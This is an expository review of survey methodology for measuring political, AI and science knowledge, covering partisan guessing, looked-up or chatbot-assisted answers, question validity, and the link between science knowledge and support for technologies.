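Some factual questions have an answer that makes one party look good. A person who doesn't know may choose the answer that favors their side, and a person who does know may give a wrong answer on purpose, which researchers call partisan cheerleading. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for accuracy sharply reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. This suggests that much of the difference did not reflect sincere beliefs.

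Shen and colleagues showed that wording can create such a gap. In 2012, they asked a national sample whether unemployment had risen or fallen since the 2010 elections. It had fallen, which was good news for a Democratic president. Democrats were 4 percentage points more likely than Republicans to answer correctly when the question mentioned that Republicans had won back control of Congress in those elections, and 20 points more likely when it mentioned that Democrats had kept the Senate. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so the respondents who saw each wording should have known about the same amount about unemployment.

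In another of their experiments, Mechanical Turk workers answered nine questions on disputed subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace. With wording typical of media polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to give a correct answer when it suited their party. The gap fell to about 21 points when the survey offered "don't know" and discouraged guessing, and to about 10 when only completely confident answers counted. Shen and colleagues infer that most of the gap comes from people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favour. An earlier study by Markus Prior, Sood and Kabir Khanna had attributed such gaps to people who know the correct answer but give the one that favours their party.

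However, the confidence rule can appear more successful than it is. In a follow-up experiment, the gap between the parties nearly vanished on three questions about health care and greenhouse gases. But the share of answers counted as correct also fell, from between 18% and 30% to 2% or less, so the parties could not have differed by much.

Partisan guessing can also make a bad quiz look reliable. The version closest to a media poll had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.74, but its scores had an average correlation of only 0.11 with political interest, participation and education. The version without the features that encourage guessing had a lower alpha, 0.65, but a higher average correlation, 0.30. People who guess in their party's favour do so repeatedly, which inflates alpha just as looking up every answer does.

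Roush and Sood collected 187 questions with partisan implications from 47 American surveys between 1986 and 2016. The average gap between the parties was about 6.5 points, and in roughly 30% of cases the party embarrassed by the fact did better. Some of the largest gaps came from questions with vague answer options, which people can interpret in their party's favour.

Even a moderate amount of this guessing is a problem for a study of policy attitudes. Suppose a two-option question asks whether reported harms from AI rose last year, and they did. Among both supporters and opponents of regulation, 20% know this. If 70% of the remaining supporters and 40% of the remaining opponents guess that harms rose, supporters will score 76% and opponents 52%. Supporters will appear more knowledgeable, although the two groups know the same amount. A question about which company develops an AI product is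 much less likely to create this false difference, because the right answer doesn't favour either side.

### Looked-up answers

Respondents to online surveys can also look up the answers. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit, 2016) describes ten studies from 2014 and 2015 that asked people afterwards whether they had received help. Between 24% and 41% of students said yes, compared with 13% to 14% in two national samples and 4% to 7% on Mechanical Turk. Students who admitted getting help spent a median of 27 seconds per question, while other students spent 13.

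Clifford and Jerit then tried to discourage searching in an experiment with 845 students, who answered eight questions:

| What students saw | Admitted getting help | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard introduction | 41% | 5.1 |
| A strongly worded request not to search | 22% | 4.5 |
| A request not to search and a 30-second limit | 16% | 4.3 |
| A pledge: "Will you answer the following questions without help from outside sources?" | 10% | 4.4 |

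The time limit produced the lowest scores, but it may have cut off honest people who needed longer to think. In a national sample, the pledge, but not the time limit, made quiz scores a somewhat better predictor of how many considerations people could list on gun control and health care.

To estimate how many points a search adds, Smith, Clifford and Jerit told a random group of students that they could look up answers and asked others to pledge not to. They included a "catch" question about the year of an obscure court case, which almost nobody could answer without searching. On a six-question quiz, 69% of the first group searched and averaged 4.8 correct answers, while 20% of the second group searched and averaged 3.6. The first group's search rate was 49 percentage points higher and its average score was 1.2 higher, so searching added about 1.2/0.49 ≈ 2.4 correct answers for each student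 who searched only because it was allowed.

Searching also changed what the scores measured. When Smith and colleagues allowed it, a rise of one standard deviation in political interest went with a rise of 0.13 standard deviations in the quiz score, down from 0.28 when they discouraged it. The figure for the effort people put into the survey rose from 0.03 to 0.36. The correction for attenuation can't fix this, because the errors that searching introduces aren't random. In a second experiment, the coefficient linking quiz scores to the consistency of people's policy positions fell from 0.15 to 0.04 when students could search, though this drop could be due to chance.

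*Who's cheating on your survey?* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) is more reassuring. It used records of the websites that 685 Germans visited while answering surveys. Over four rounds, 23% of respondents looked up at least one answer, but rescoring those answers as incorrect hardly changed the links between knowledge and characteristics such as education and interest. The two findings are compatible, because few of the German respondents looked up any particular answer (1% to 8% on average, depending on the type of question). In simulations by Smith and colleagues, the link between knowledge and voter turnout disappeared only when about 32% of a national sample had searched. The German respondents had agreed to let a polling company record their browsing, which may have made them more careful, and the records don't cover unregistered devices.

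The browsing records also show that other methods of detecting searches are unreliable. About two-thirds of the German respondents visited other websites during a survey, but only a third of them looked up an answer. A model based on response times and other data missed 40% of the searches, and 40% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. In an American panel whose members had pledged not to search, Munzert and colleagues caught only 4 of 409 people searching, and none of the four admitted it, so self-reports may miss many searches.

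### Chatbots and automated respondents

Mechanical Turk workers searched least in Clifford and Jerit's studies, probably because time spent searching costs them money. Using a chatbot, however, can save them time. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to take surveys about drones and looked for chatbot text in their open-ended answers. They suspected over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot in some conditions, but under 10% on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. When they asked a group of 50 on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none. They relied mainly on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm who had used a chatbot. These rates are also weak evidence about multiple-choice quizzes, where a hurried worker can click at random faster than a chatbot can answer.

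According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably machine-written, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool.

Using a chatbot to find an answer can be a legitimate way to learn about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British survey in which 9% of respondents had recently used chatbots for political information. The study also found that people learned as much from chatbots as from searching for themselves. A researcher who wants to know what people could find out before voting might let them look up answers, as Prior and Lupia did with their 24-hour quiz, but should label the resulting score differently from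 a score based on memory.

Software can now also complete a whole survey with no person involved. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily catch simple uses of AI but do little better than chance when a program imitates a particular kind of respondent throughout. Such programs still left traces in their behaviour, and combining these traces improved detection. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Sean Westwood warned in 2025 of a "potential existential threat" to online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others had overstated the danger and mixed up separate risks. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

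How much automated respondents change the correlation between knowledge and attitudes depends heavily on their share of the sample. Suppose that knowledge and support for regulation are unrelated among the real people in a survey. These people average 50% on the quiz, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the standard deviation of their support is 1.5 on a seven-point scale. Automated respondents answer every question correctly, and their average support is one point higher than that of real people. If they make up 1% of the sample, the correlation is about 0.01, which is negligible. If they make up 16%, it is about 0.14, roughly what a three-question AI quiz would show if the true correlation were 0.30.

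## Which facts should count as knowledge of AI and AI policy?

A quiz can measure something other than what its name suggests, even if nobody guesses, looks up the answers or uses a bot. In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults six questions about which everyday things use AI. The email question listed four features: marking a message as read, sending it at a set time, sorting messages by date and categorizing a message as spam. The last was correct, and 51% chose it. Between 57% and 68% correctly answered each of the other five questions, which were about shopping, music, customer service, health products and home devices.

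The scores are very reliable for such a short quiz. Cronbach's alpha is 0.83, which implies an average correlation between the questions of about 0.45, compared with 0.33 for Delli Carpini and Keeter's five questions. All six questions were answered correctly by 30% of respondents, whereas about 5% would have done so if knowing one answer were unrelated to knowing another.

One reason for this consistency is that the questions are so alike. Someone can get a perfect score by always choosing the option in which software makes a judgment, such as recommending a product or recognizing a visitor, without knowing how AI systems work, who makes them or which laws apply to them. Pew fairly described the result as awareness of AI in daily life. An analyst who relabels it "knowledge of AI" and compares it with support for regulation has a validity problem that a high alpha doesn't solve. Boudreau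 and Lupia (2011), in *Political Knowledge*, make the same point about political quizzes. If the same people tend to get a set of questions right, the questions have something in common, but that doesn't show that they represent political knowledge, because a researcher picked them.

### General facts and policy facts

*The Question(s) of Political Knowledge* (Barabas, Jerit and colleagues, 2014) offers a useful way to sort such questions. It classifies 335 questions from 31 American surveys conducted from 2007 to 2010. It separates policy-specific facts from general ones about the institutions and people of government, and recent facts, which had become true within about 100 days before the survey, from older ones. The last column of the table shows how much more likely a typical person with a four-year college degree was to answer correctly than one with a high school diploma.

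| Type of fact | Example | Advantage of a degree |
|---|---|---|
| General, settled | Who is the prime minister of Britain? | 27 points |
| General, recent | To what cabinet position has Obama just nominated Hillary Clinton? (December 2008) | 25 points |
| Policy-specific, settled | Are children born in the US to illegal immigrants automatically citizens? | 12 points |
| Policy-specific, recent | Does Bush plan to increase or decrease the number of troops in Iraq? (February 2007) | 7 points |

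Barabas and colleagues had expected education to matter less for policy facts. Schools teach how government works more than they teach current policy, and people affected by a policy have a reason to learn about it whatever their schooling. Education is therefore a more serious confounder when researchers relate attitudes to scores on a general quiz, because high and low scorers will differ more in education than they would on a policy quiz.

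News coverage had a clear effect only on recent general facts. Going from no coverage to the heaviest coverage raised the chance of a correct answer by 55 percentage points, although the range of uncertainty is wide, from 20 to 77 points. Barabas and colleagues had also expected an effect on recent policy facts. They suggest they may have missed it because news stories are hard to match with questions about details of legislation.

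The types of knowledge can also be related to attitudes in opposite ways, which a total score can hide. In a February 2007 survey, total scores on a 25-question quiz had almost no association with approval of President Bush (a coefficient of −0.03, with a standard error of 0.05). But people who knew more settled general facts approved of Bush less (−0.67), while people who knew more recent general facts approved of him more (+0.63). Only a few of the surveys had questions of all four types, so it is unclear how common such reversals are.

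Differences in technology knowledge between education groups can depend on which facts a survey asks about. Sidoti and Vogels (2023), in *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*, asked 5,101 American adults nine questions in May 2023. When asked how large language models such as ChatGPT come up with answers, 49% of college graduates and 17% of people with no more than a high school diploma answered correctly. The differences were smaller on two questions about federal privacy law, which few people in any group could answer.

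### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

The public can look well informed or ignorant depending on which of the nine questions a pollster asks. Respondents did best at picking out the most secure password (87%) and knowing that Elon Musk ran Tesla and Twitter (80%) and that Facebook had changed its name to Meta (77%). A pollster who asked only these three questions would report an average score of 81%. Respondents averaged 25% on the three hardest questions, which covered how language models work (32%), whether the United States has a national privacy law (23%) and the age below which websites need a parent's consent to collect a child's data (21%).

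The median score on the full quiz was five out of nine, and none of the five easiest questions was about AI or the law. A person could therefore reach the median without knowing what a deepfake is, which 42% knew, or answering any of the three hardest questions correctly.

Craig Burnett's *Reconsidering the Construct Validity of “Political Knowledge”* (2016) reports on a survey that compared knowledge of politics with knowledge of other subjects. How ignorant people seem about politics, relative to those other subjects, depends heavily on which questions the researcher picks. A claim that the public knows too little about AI needs a similar comparison, since a score of 25% may be poor or ordinary for facts that people rarely use.

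Burnett and McCubbins (2018), in *Is political knowledge unique?*, found that political knowledge lies largely on the same dimension as knowledge of shopping, sports, geography and the rules of the road. This helps explain how a few questions can stand in for many. It also means that an association between AI quiz scores and policy attitudes may mainly reflect general knowledge rather than knowledge of AI. A researcher could check this by adding a few questions on unrelated subjects and testing whether AI quiz scores still predict attitudes after controlling for scores on those questions.

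### Does the fact help with a decision?

Arthur Lupia has a more basic objection to how researchers choose facts. In *Necessary Conditions for Improving Civic Competence*, he starts from a task, such as voting as one would if one knew where the candidates stood on a list of major issues. Suppose a person who knows facts X, Y and Z can do this. Someone who doesn't know Z might still be able to, because X and Y might be enough, or another fact might serve in place of Z. To infer incompetence from a wrong answer, a researcher would have to show that no other set of facts would be enough. Lupia points out that few, if any, of the things citizens have to do require knowing the chief justice's name.

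In *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* (2006), Lupia suspects that experts write quizzes about the facts they use in their own work, and calls this a form of elitism. It is like a mechanic insisting that political commentators know how to repair cars. AI quizzes carry a similar risk. In April 2026, YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stands for. People who work in AI use the term routinely, but someone can know that it means "large language model" without knowing how one works, and no policy depends on what the abbreviation stands for.

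Experiments show that people can sometimes do well without the facts. Boudreau and Lupia describe one in which people solved math problems with advice from another participant. When the adviser was paid if they succeeded, or faced a large enough penalty for lying, people with low math scores on a college entrance test did about as well as those with high scores. They also describe mock elections in which about 70% of people voted for the candidate they would have chosen with full information, but shortcuts helped people who knew and cared about politics and hurt those who didn't. Good advice can replace knowledge if a person can recognize a trustworthy adviser. That may be hard in AI policy, where many of the people who know most work for companies that new rules would restrict.

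The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Lupia on Econlib (2009) that every serious researcher had long known that quiz facts are neither necessary nor sufficient for voting well. This is a reasonable defence of a quiz used only as a sign of wider knowledge, as a vocabulary test is. The researcher then needs evidence that high scorers also know the wider facts, and a quiz about spam filters and playlists gives little evidence that they know about AI policy.

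Lupia's standard is hard to apply directly to policy attitudes, because no level of support for a policy is correct. A weaker but more practical test is to include a fact in the quiz if learning it would give some people a good reason to change their support for the policy. The fact doesn't have to be necessary, and it can raise some people's support while lowering others'.

### Four kinds of fact about AI

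Applying this test is easier if we separate the kinds of fact that AI quizzes tend to mix.

| Kind of fact | Example | A policy for which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How systems work | Language models learn word patterns from text | Limits on the text that companies may use for training |
| Where people use them | Some security cameras use AI to recognize visitors | A duty to tell people when AI is identifying them |
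| Who makes them | Google makes the Gemini chatbot | Rules that apply only to the largest companies |
| What the law says | Whether a national privacy law exists | A new privacy law |

Knowledge of one kind is a weak predictor of knowledge of another. An engineer may understand in detail how AI models are trained without ever having read a statute. Existing quizzes cover these kinds of knowledge unevenly. Pew's 2022 quiz is entirely about where people use AI. Its 2023 quiz has two questions on AI and two on privacy law, but its two questions about companies concern Musk's businesses and Facebook's new name. None of Lundgren and Tallberg's three questions is about the law.

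### How AI questions go out of date

The Pew scores describe what Americans knew in 2022 and 2023, and the questions have aged, partly because new products change what counts as a correct answer. In 2023, Sidoti and Vogels marked people wrong for answering that language models "search the internet and summarize what the top results say". In April 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 264 users of Google's Gemini how they had used it, and 47% said they had seen an AI-generated summary or answer at the top of ordinary search results. A person who gives the "search" answer today may be accurately describing a product they use. The system behind it still relies on patterns it learned in training, so both answers are partly right.

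Pew's 2022 quiz has a milder case, an incorrect option about programming a thermostat to change the temperature at certain times. In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) told respondents that some thermostats use AI to learn heating and cooling patterns. A timer still doesn't need AI, so the 2022 answer is still correct, but someone who owns one of these thermostats could easily choose the "wrong" option for a good reason.

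News coverage changes how hard a question is even when the answer stays the same. The share of Americans who say they have heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). On the 2022 quiz, people who had heard a lot averaged 4.7 correct answers out of six, those who had heard a little averaged 3.8, and those who had heard nothing averaged 1.4. If each group still scored the same, the larger share of people who have heard a lot would raise the national average from 3.7 to about 4.1. This estimate is rough because people who have only recently heard a lot may know less than those who already had in 2022. A higher average would also make the quiz less useful. All six questions were already fairly easy in 2022, and more perfect scores would leave fewer differences in knowledge to compare with attitudes.

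A change in the law can also change which answer is correct. When Sidoti and Vogels asked whether the United States had a national privacy law setting common standards for companies' use of data, 23% correctly said no, 24% said yes and 52% weren't sure. If Congress passed such a law and nobody changed their answer, the share of correct answers would barely move, from 23% to 24%, even though they would all come from people who had been wrong before.

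Putting a date in the question prevents some of these errors. The question about Musk's companies began "As of April 2023", so its answer key was still correct when the results came out in August, although Musk had stepped down as Twitter's chief executive by then. A date also turns a question about the present into one about the past, so dated questions work better in a single survey than in one that researchers repeat for years.

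### Opinions in the answer key

A newer survey question, described in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra 2026), asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The correct answer, that it is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", was chosen by 28% of respondents. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

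The word "guessing" expresses an opinion. Someone who understands the process may object that a model calculates which words are likely, and that "guessing" makes this sound baseless. Someone who distrusts AI may choose the answer because it sounds dismissive. If distrustful people also want more regulation, the question will produce an association between knowledge and support for regulation even when neither group knows more. The 2023 question has a similar but smaller flaw, because one of its wrong options described prewritten responses produced "without any understanding of what was being asked", and whether language models understand anything is disputed.

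Comparing the 28% with the 32% from 2023 can't show whether knowledge rose or fell. In 2023, 53% of respondents chose "not sure", while the four answers in the newer survey add up to 100%, so almost everyone must have picked one. The standard correction for guessing gives 27% for 2023 and only 4% for the newer survey, but it is unreliable here, because so many people chose the database and so few chose the hidden person that the wrong answers can't have been random. The two surveys also offered different wrong answers. *Response options and the measurement of political knowledge* reports an experiment on a national sample in which the number and difficulty of the options had large effects on how much people seemed to know.

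Researchers can catch many contested answers before a survey by showing the answer key to an AI enthusiast and an AI critic who both know the subject. If the two disagree about which answer is correct, the question belongs with the attitude questions. Even questions about plain facts need checking. One question in Burnett's quiz, apparently about the first woman nominated for vice president, did not specify a major party, although Theodora Nathan had run on the Libertarian ticket in 1972.

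### Four questions for one policy

Suppose a researcher is studying support for a national law that sets common standards for what companies can do with information people give to AI chatbots. Respondents rate their support from 1 to 7. The quiz has one question of each kind.

| Question and correct answer | Why the answer should bear on support |
|---|---|
| When a chatbot answers without searching the web, how does it produce the answer? *From word patterns it learned from large amounts of text.* | A company can delete a record from a database, but removing what a model has learned is much harder. Rules that apply only after training may come too late. |
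| In an April 2026 survey, about what share of Americans said they used AI to get health advice: 3%, 30%, 60% or 90%? *30%.* | The more often people discuss their health with AI, the more sensitive the information that the law would protect. |
| The company that makes the Gemini chatbot also runs which email service? *Gmail.* | A company with both products could combine what people tell the chatbot with what is in their email, unless a rule prevents it. |
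| Is there a general federal privacy law that limits how American companies of every kind may use the data they gather? *No, as of May 2023; check again before the survey.* | People who believe that such a law exists have less reason to want another one. |

The health figure comes from YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 Americans. Questions that ask for a percentage did poorly in Delli Carpini and Keeter's tests, so the options here are far enough apart that a respondent needs only a rough idea of the figure. The first question mentions searching because a chatbot that can search the web may combine what it finds with what it learned in training. The question also avoids the word "guessing".

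The answer to the first question could move support either way. A person who cares most about privacy may want strict limits before training begins, while a person who worries about cost may decide the law would be too hard to follow. The other three answers mostly give people reasons to support the law, which is a weakness because supporters who guess the answers that suit their view would appear better informed. The researcher could replace the Gmail question with the one about children's data. Its correct answer in 2023 was that websites needed a parent's consent for children under 13, and this existing protection gives people a reason to see less need for a new law.

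The researcher could test the reasons in the table by telling a random half of respondents the correct answers before asking about the law, much as Martin Gilens did with facts about crime and foreign aid. If learning a fact doesn't change anyone's support, the fact has little bearing on the attitude in practice, even if the reason for including it seemed good.

The four questions will probably have a low alpha, since knowing who runs Gmail has little to do with knowing privacy law. That would be a serious fault in a quiz meant to measure one general trait. Here the researcher can report four results instead of one total, each comparing support between people who got a question right and people who got it wrong. Each result rests on a single question, so random error will weaken it considerably. Adding a second question on each fact would help more than adding a fifth topic.

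## Do people who know more science support new technologies more?

On average they do, but the link is weak and depends on the technology. Researchers have much more evidence about science knowledge than about AI knowledge, because surveys in dozens of countries have included both textbook science questions and attitude questions since the late 1980s.

### The 193 surveys

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries, almost all from 1989 to 2004. They used respondents' raw answers instead of published results. This let them calculate every association the same way and reduced the risk of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to get published.

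Each survey had a quiz of four to ten questions, mostly true-or-false. Some quizzes had questions on general science, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. Others had questions on biology and genetics, such as whether only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. The attitude questions covered science in general, nuclear power, genetic medicine, genetically modified food or environmental science. Allum and colleagues regressed each attitude in each survey on quiz scores, controlling for gender, age and education, which gave them 499 coefficients.

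The 499 coefficients aren't independent, because those from the same survey or country tend to be similar. Allum and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which separates the variation within surveys from the variation between surveys and between countries. The average coefficient was 0.08. If two people of the same gender, age and education differ by one standard deviation in their quiz scores, the higher scorer will on average be 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, that is less than a tenth of a point.

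Squaring the coefficient of 0.08 implies that quiz scores explain about 0.6% of the variance in attitudes. The exact figure is slightly lower because the control variables already account for some of the differences in quiz scores. For general quizzes and general attitudes, the coefficient was 0.14, which implies just under 2%. If 0.14 were a simple correlation between two bell-shaped measures, about 54% of people in the top half on the quiz would be in the more favourable half on attitudes, compared with 46% of those in the bottom half.

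The small average coefficient is unlikely to be due only to which surveys Allum and colleagues found. When they added 200 invented coefficients of zero, the average fell to 0.05 but was still statistically significant.

### Differences between technologies

About 88% of the variation in the coefficients was within surveys, where the same people answered questions on different subjects. The standard deviation of this variation was about 0.08, as large as the average coefficient. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, nearly one in five is negative. A single survey can therefore show no link, or a negative one, even when the average is positive.

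Adding up the coefficients in the full model gives the expected association for each combination of quiz and attitude:

| Attitude toward | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no surveys |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

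The figures for genetic medicine are imprecise, and the 0.22 is not reliably different from the 0.14 for science in general. The figures for food and the environment are clearly lower than 0.14. People who know more textbook science are hardly more favourable to genetically modified food than people who know less.

The negative figure for the environment may result more from the questions than from opposition to technology. One statement was that science will fix environmental damage without people having to live very differently. A well-informed person could support environmental research and still reject that statement.

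Allum and colleagues concluded that knowledge matters most when it concerns the same subject as the attitude. They wrote that using the biology quiz restored the association with attitudes to food to about the level found for general knowledge and general attitudes. Their coefficients support this less strongly. For food, the coefficients sum to 0.136 − 0.105 − 0.051 + 0.093 ≈ 0.07, about half the 0.14 for general knowledge and general attitudes. For genetic medicine, where biology should also be the relevant subject, the biology quiz did worse than the general one. No survey had both kinds of quiz, so these comparisons are also between different surveys, which often worded their attitude questions differently.

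### Differences between countries

Only about 10% of the variation in the association between science knowledge and attitudes was between countries, a standard deviation of 0.03. The average association would therefore be between 0.05 and 0.11 in about two-thirds of countries. This was surprising because Martin Bauer, John Durant and Geoffrey Evans had reported in 1994 that the link was weakest in the richest and poorest European countries. They argued that people in industrialising countries see science as the way to prosperity, while people in richer countries take science for granted and question it more.

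Allum and colleagues found no effect of national income. They suspected that earlier researchers had overestimated it by analysing only country averages. The link between knowledge and attitudes was slightly stronger where more young people were in higher education, by about 0.01 for every ten percentage points. They warned that this could reflect something else about those countries. The link was also stronger in the United States than their model predicted.

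Most of these countries were fairly rich democracies. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 144 countries with over 90% of the world's population, using the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor survey of 149,014 people. Those who knew more about science had more positive attitudes to it in every country except Morocco. After controls for education, income and other factors, the standardised coefficient for knowledge was 0.158, or about 2.5% of the variance.

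Sturgis and colleagues found the same result when they used people's ratings of their own scientific knowledge instead of quiz scores. When they put both measures in one model, each still predicted attitudes. However, some of the strongest opponents of genetically modified food rate their knowledge highly but score badly on quizzes.

The relationship was positive in nearly every country, but its strength varied a good deal. Before controls, the average slope for the knowledge score was 0.244, with a standard deviation between countries of about 0.10. If the slopes follow a bell curve, 95% of countries have a slope between about 0.04 and 0.45.

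The knowledge score is also a much weaker measure than a normal quiz. It combined three questions that the survey's designers had written for other purposes:

- whether studying diseases is part of science
- how well the respondent understood a definition of "science" and "scientists" that the interviewer had just read out
- whether the respondent had heard of vaccines before that day

The second is a self-rating. Hungary scored 69% and Vietnam 1%, a gap so wide that differences in how people answer such questions probably explain part of it.

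Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is poor, but argue that random error would make the true association larger than their estimate. That holds only if the errors are random. The answers that counted as knowledgeable were "yes", "a lot" and "yes", and the favourable answers to the attitude questions were also positive, such as "yes" to whether science will improve life for the next generation. People who tend to give positive answers to any question would therefore appear both more knowledgeable and more favourable. Sturgis and colleagues left out a fourth question, which asked whether poetry is part of science (the correct answer was "no"), because it didn't fit with the other three. A habit of saying yes could explain the poor fit, but so could translation, since the word for "science" has a broader meaning in some languages.

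### Approving of science and supporting a policy

The Wellcome attitude questions asked whether scientists' work benefits most people in the country, whether it benefits people like the respondent, and whether science and technology will improve life for the next generation. None mentioned a particular technology, a risk or a law. Many surveys measure the same kind of general approval. In a survey of 34,207 people in autumn 2024, 67% thought science and technology make our lives "easier, healthier and more comfortable", according to the European Commission's *Breakthroughs in science & technology largely outweigh challenges, think most Europeans*.

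Someone can agree with that statement while thinking about antibiotics and still want strict rules on gene editing. Respondents in the 2024 survey also wanted the benefits of science to be shared more fairly, an attitude that the European Commission's *Do Europeans trust science?* summed up as "yes, but". Support for a particular rule depends on whether people think the technology it covers will do more good than harm and whether they expect the rule to help, and people who believe science is beneficial overall can still disagree about both.

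In a 1995 British study, which Allum and colleagues review, Evans and Durant found that people who knew more textbook science were more favourable to science in general. But the association varied across specific areas of research, and better-informed people were less supportive of research on human embryos. This is hard to explain if opposition comes from misunderstanding the science. A person who objects to using embryos on moral grounds may understand the research well, and learning more about it could strengthen the objection.

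Evans and Durant also found that better-informed people's answers to different attitude questions were more consistent with one another. In *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, a 2007 review of the field, Bauer, Allum and Miller argue that knowledge makes attitudes firmer, whether positive or negative, and note that attitudes vary more among people with high scores. A 1992 study of agricultural biotechnology had found high levels of knowledge among both its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents, a pattern that the correlation alone would not show.

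The purpose of a technology can affect support as much as the science behind it. In European surveys, people who knew less about genetics saw medical uses of biotechnology as riskier for society, but knowledge made no such difference for genetically modified food. *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications* (2025) reports a survey about synthetic cells, which are laboratory-built structures that imitate living cells. In that survey, 80% of respondents would probably have accepted a cancer treatment that used synthetic cells if they needed it, and 64% would have authorised using the cells to turn carbon emissions into biofuel. The field of application was the main predictor of support. When a survey asks only about "the technology", respondents have to imagine a use for themselves.

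### The argument over the deficit model

Critics of the deficit model pointed to these differences between technologies and questioned why anyone had expected knowledge to produce support. Brian Wynne argued that scientific institutions were blaming the public for a problem the institutions had helped to cause. If experts treat the public as ignorant and don't trust it, the public will distrust them too, and surveys will record negative attitudes that seem to confirm the experts' view. On this account, people judge a technology partly by who controls it and whether regulators have been honest in the past, and a quiz question about electrons doesn't measure what they know about either.

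By 2000 this criticism had reached the British government. In the foreword to *Science and the Public* (2000), published by the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust, the science minister and the trust's director wrote that "most of us agree" the deficit model had become less relevant. They wanted to replace it with public engagement, meaning discussion between scientists and the public.

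Some early research also built the deficit model into its definitions. Jon Miller's 1983 definition of scientific literacy included an appreciation of the benefits of science, as Bauer and colleagues point out. Under that definition, a well-informed critic can't count as scientifically literate, so literacy and approval are partly linked by definition. Later quizzes avoid this problem by scoring factual answers separately from attitudes.

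Bauer and colleagues accept much of the criticism but object that it came to discredit surveys themselves. A researcher can ask about knowledge in a survey without assuming that ignorance causes opposition, and the answers may show that it doesn't.

In 2004, Patrick Sturgis and Nick Allum used answers to the 1996 British Social Attitudes survey to test the deficit model alongside its critics' argument that people need to understand the political and regulatory setting of science. The critics had mostly relied on case studies. Sturgis and Allum found that scientific knowledge was clearly related to attitudes, but that its effect depended on what people knew about the wider setting. This supports part of each side's case. Scientific knowledge matters, as the deficit model claims, but the same textbook fact may affect two people's attitudes differently if only one of them knows how government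 works.

Trust doesn't seem to fully explain the link between knowledge and support either. In an American study by Susanna Priest, people who knew more about genetics supported biotechnology more, even after she controlled for their trust in institutions.

Values may predict support for new technologies better than education does. The editorial *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025* describes a survey by DuBois and colleagues of nearly 5,000 American adults about genomic medicine, including genetic testing, genome editing and mRNA vaccines. Acceptance of evolution and a moral commitment to promoting health within spiritual communities were the strongest predictors of support, ahead of education, political affiliation and general trust in institutions.

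Acceptance of evolution is hard to classify, however. DuBois and colleagues treat it as part of a person's worldview, but many science quizzes ask whether humans developed from earlier species and count "true" as correct. Someone who knows what biologists think but rejects it on religious grounds loses a point. The quiz score then partly measures religious belief, which also affects attitudes to embryo research and genome editing. An analyst can check how much this matters by recalculating the association between quiz scores and support without that question.

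Values can also change the direction of the link between knowledge and support. Sturgis and colleagues cite studies in which people who know more are more supportive overall, but not among conservatives or religious people. On some issues, political division is therefore wider among people who know more.

### Problems with the measures

Rafael Pardo and Félix Calvo made more technical objections. In 2002 they reanalysed a European survey from 1992 and found that its attitude scales were poorly defined mixtures of questions, some of which went back to the 1950s. Two years later they criticised the standard science quiz because its Cronbach's alpha was low, some questions worked differently across countries, and many were so easy that they couldn't separate people who knew a fair amount from people who knew a lot.

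Allum and colleagues agree that these criticisms have some merit, but argue that the scales are still useful as approximate measures, which Pardo and Calvo also accept. They add that pooling many different surveys is the best way to reduce the problem. Pooling cancels errors that differ from survey to survey, such as when odd question wording raises the association in one year and lowers it in another. But it can't correct attenuation, because random error shrinks the association in every survey and therefore also shrinks the average of the 499 coefficients.

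Suppose the quizzes and the attitude scales both had a reliability of 0.60. The coefficient of 0.14 for general knowledge and general attitudes would then correspond to a true value of about 0.14/0.60 ≈ 0.23, or 5% of the variance. The true value would be somewhat higher, because controlling for education shrinks the coefficient further. Pardo and Calvo's criticism is therefore a reason to think that knowledge matters more than the published figures suggest, although probably not enough to make it a major influence.

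Other problems could make the published association too large. Gender, age and education were the only controls available in all 193 surveys, so the analysis did not control for interest in science, which might lead people both to learn more and to approve more. Neither Allum and colleagues nor Sturgis and colleagues claim that knowledge causes favourable attitudes. Sturgis and colleagues note that favourable attitudes could instead lead to knowledge, since people who like science have more reason to read about it.

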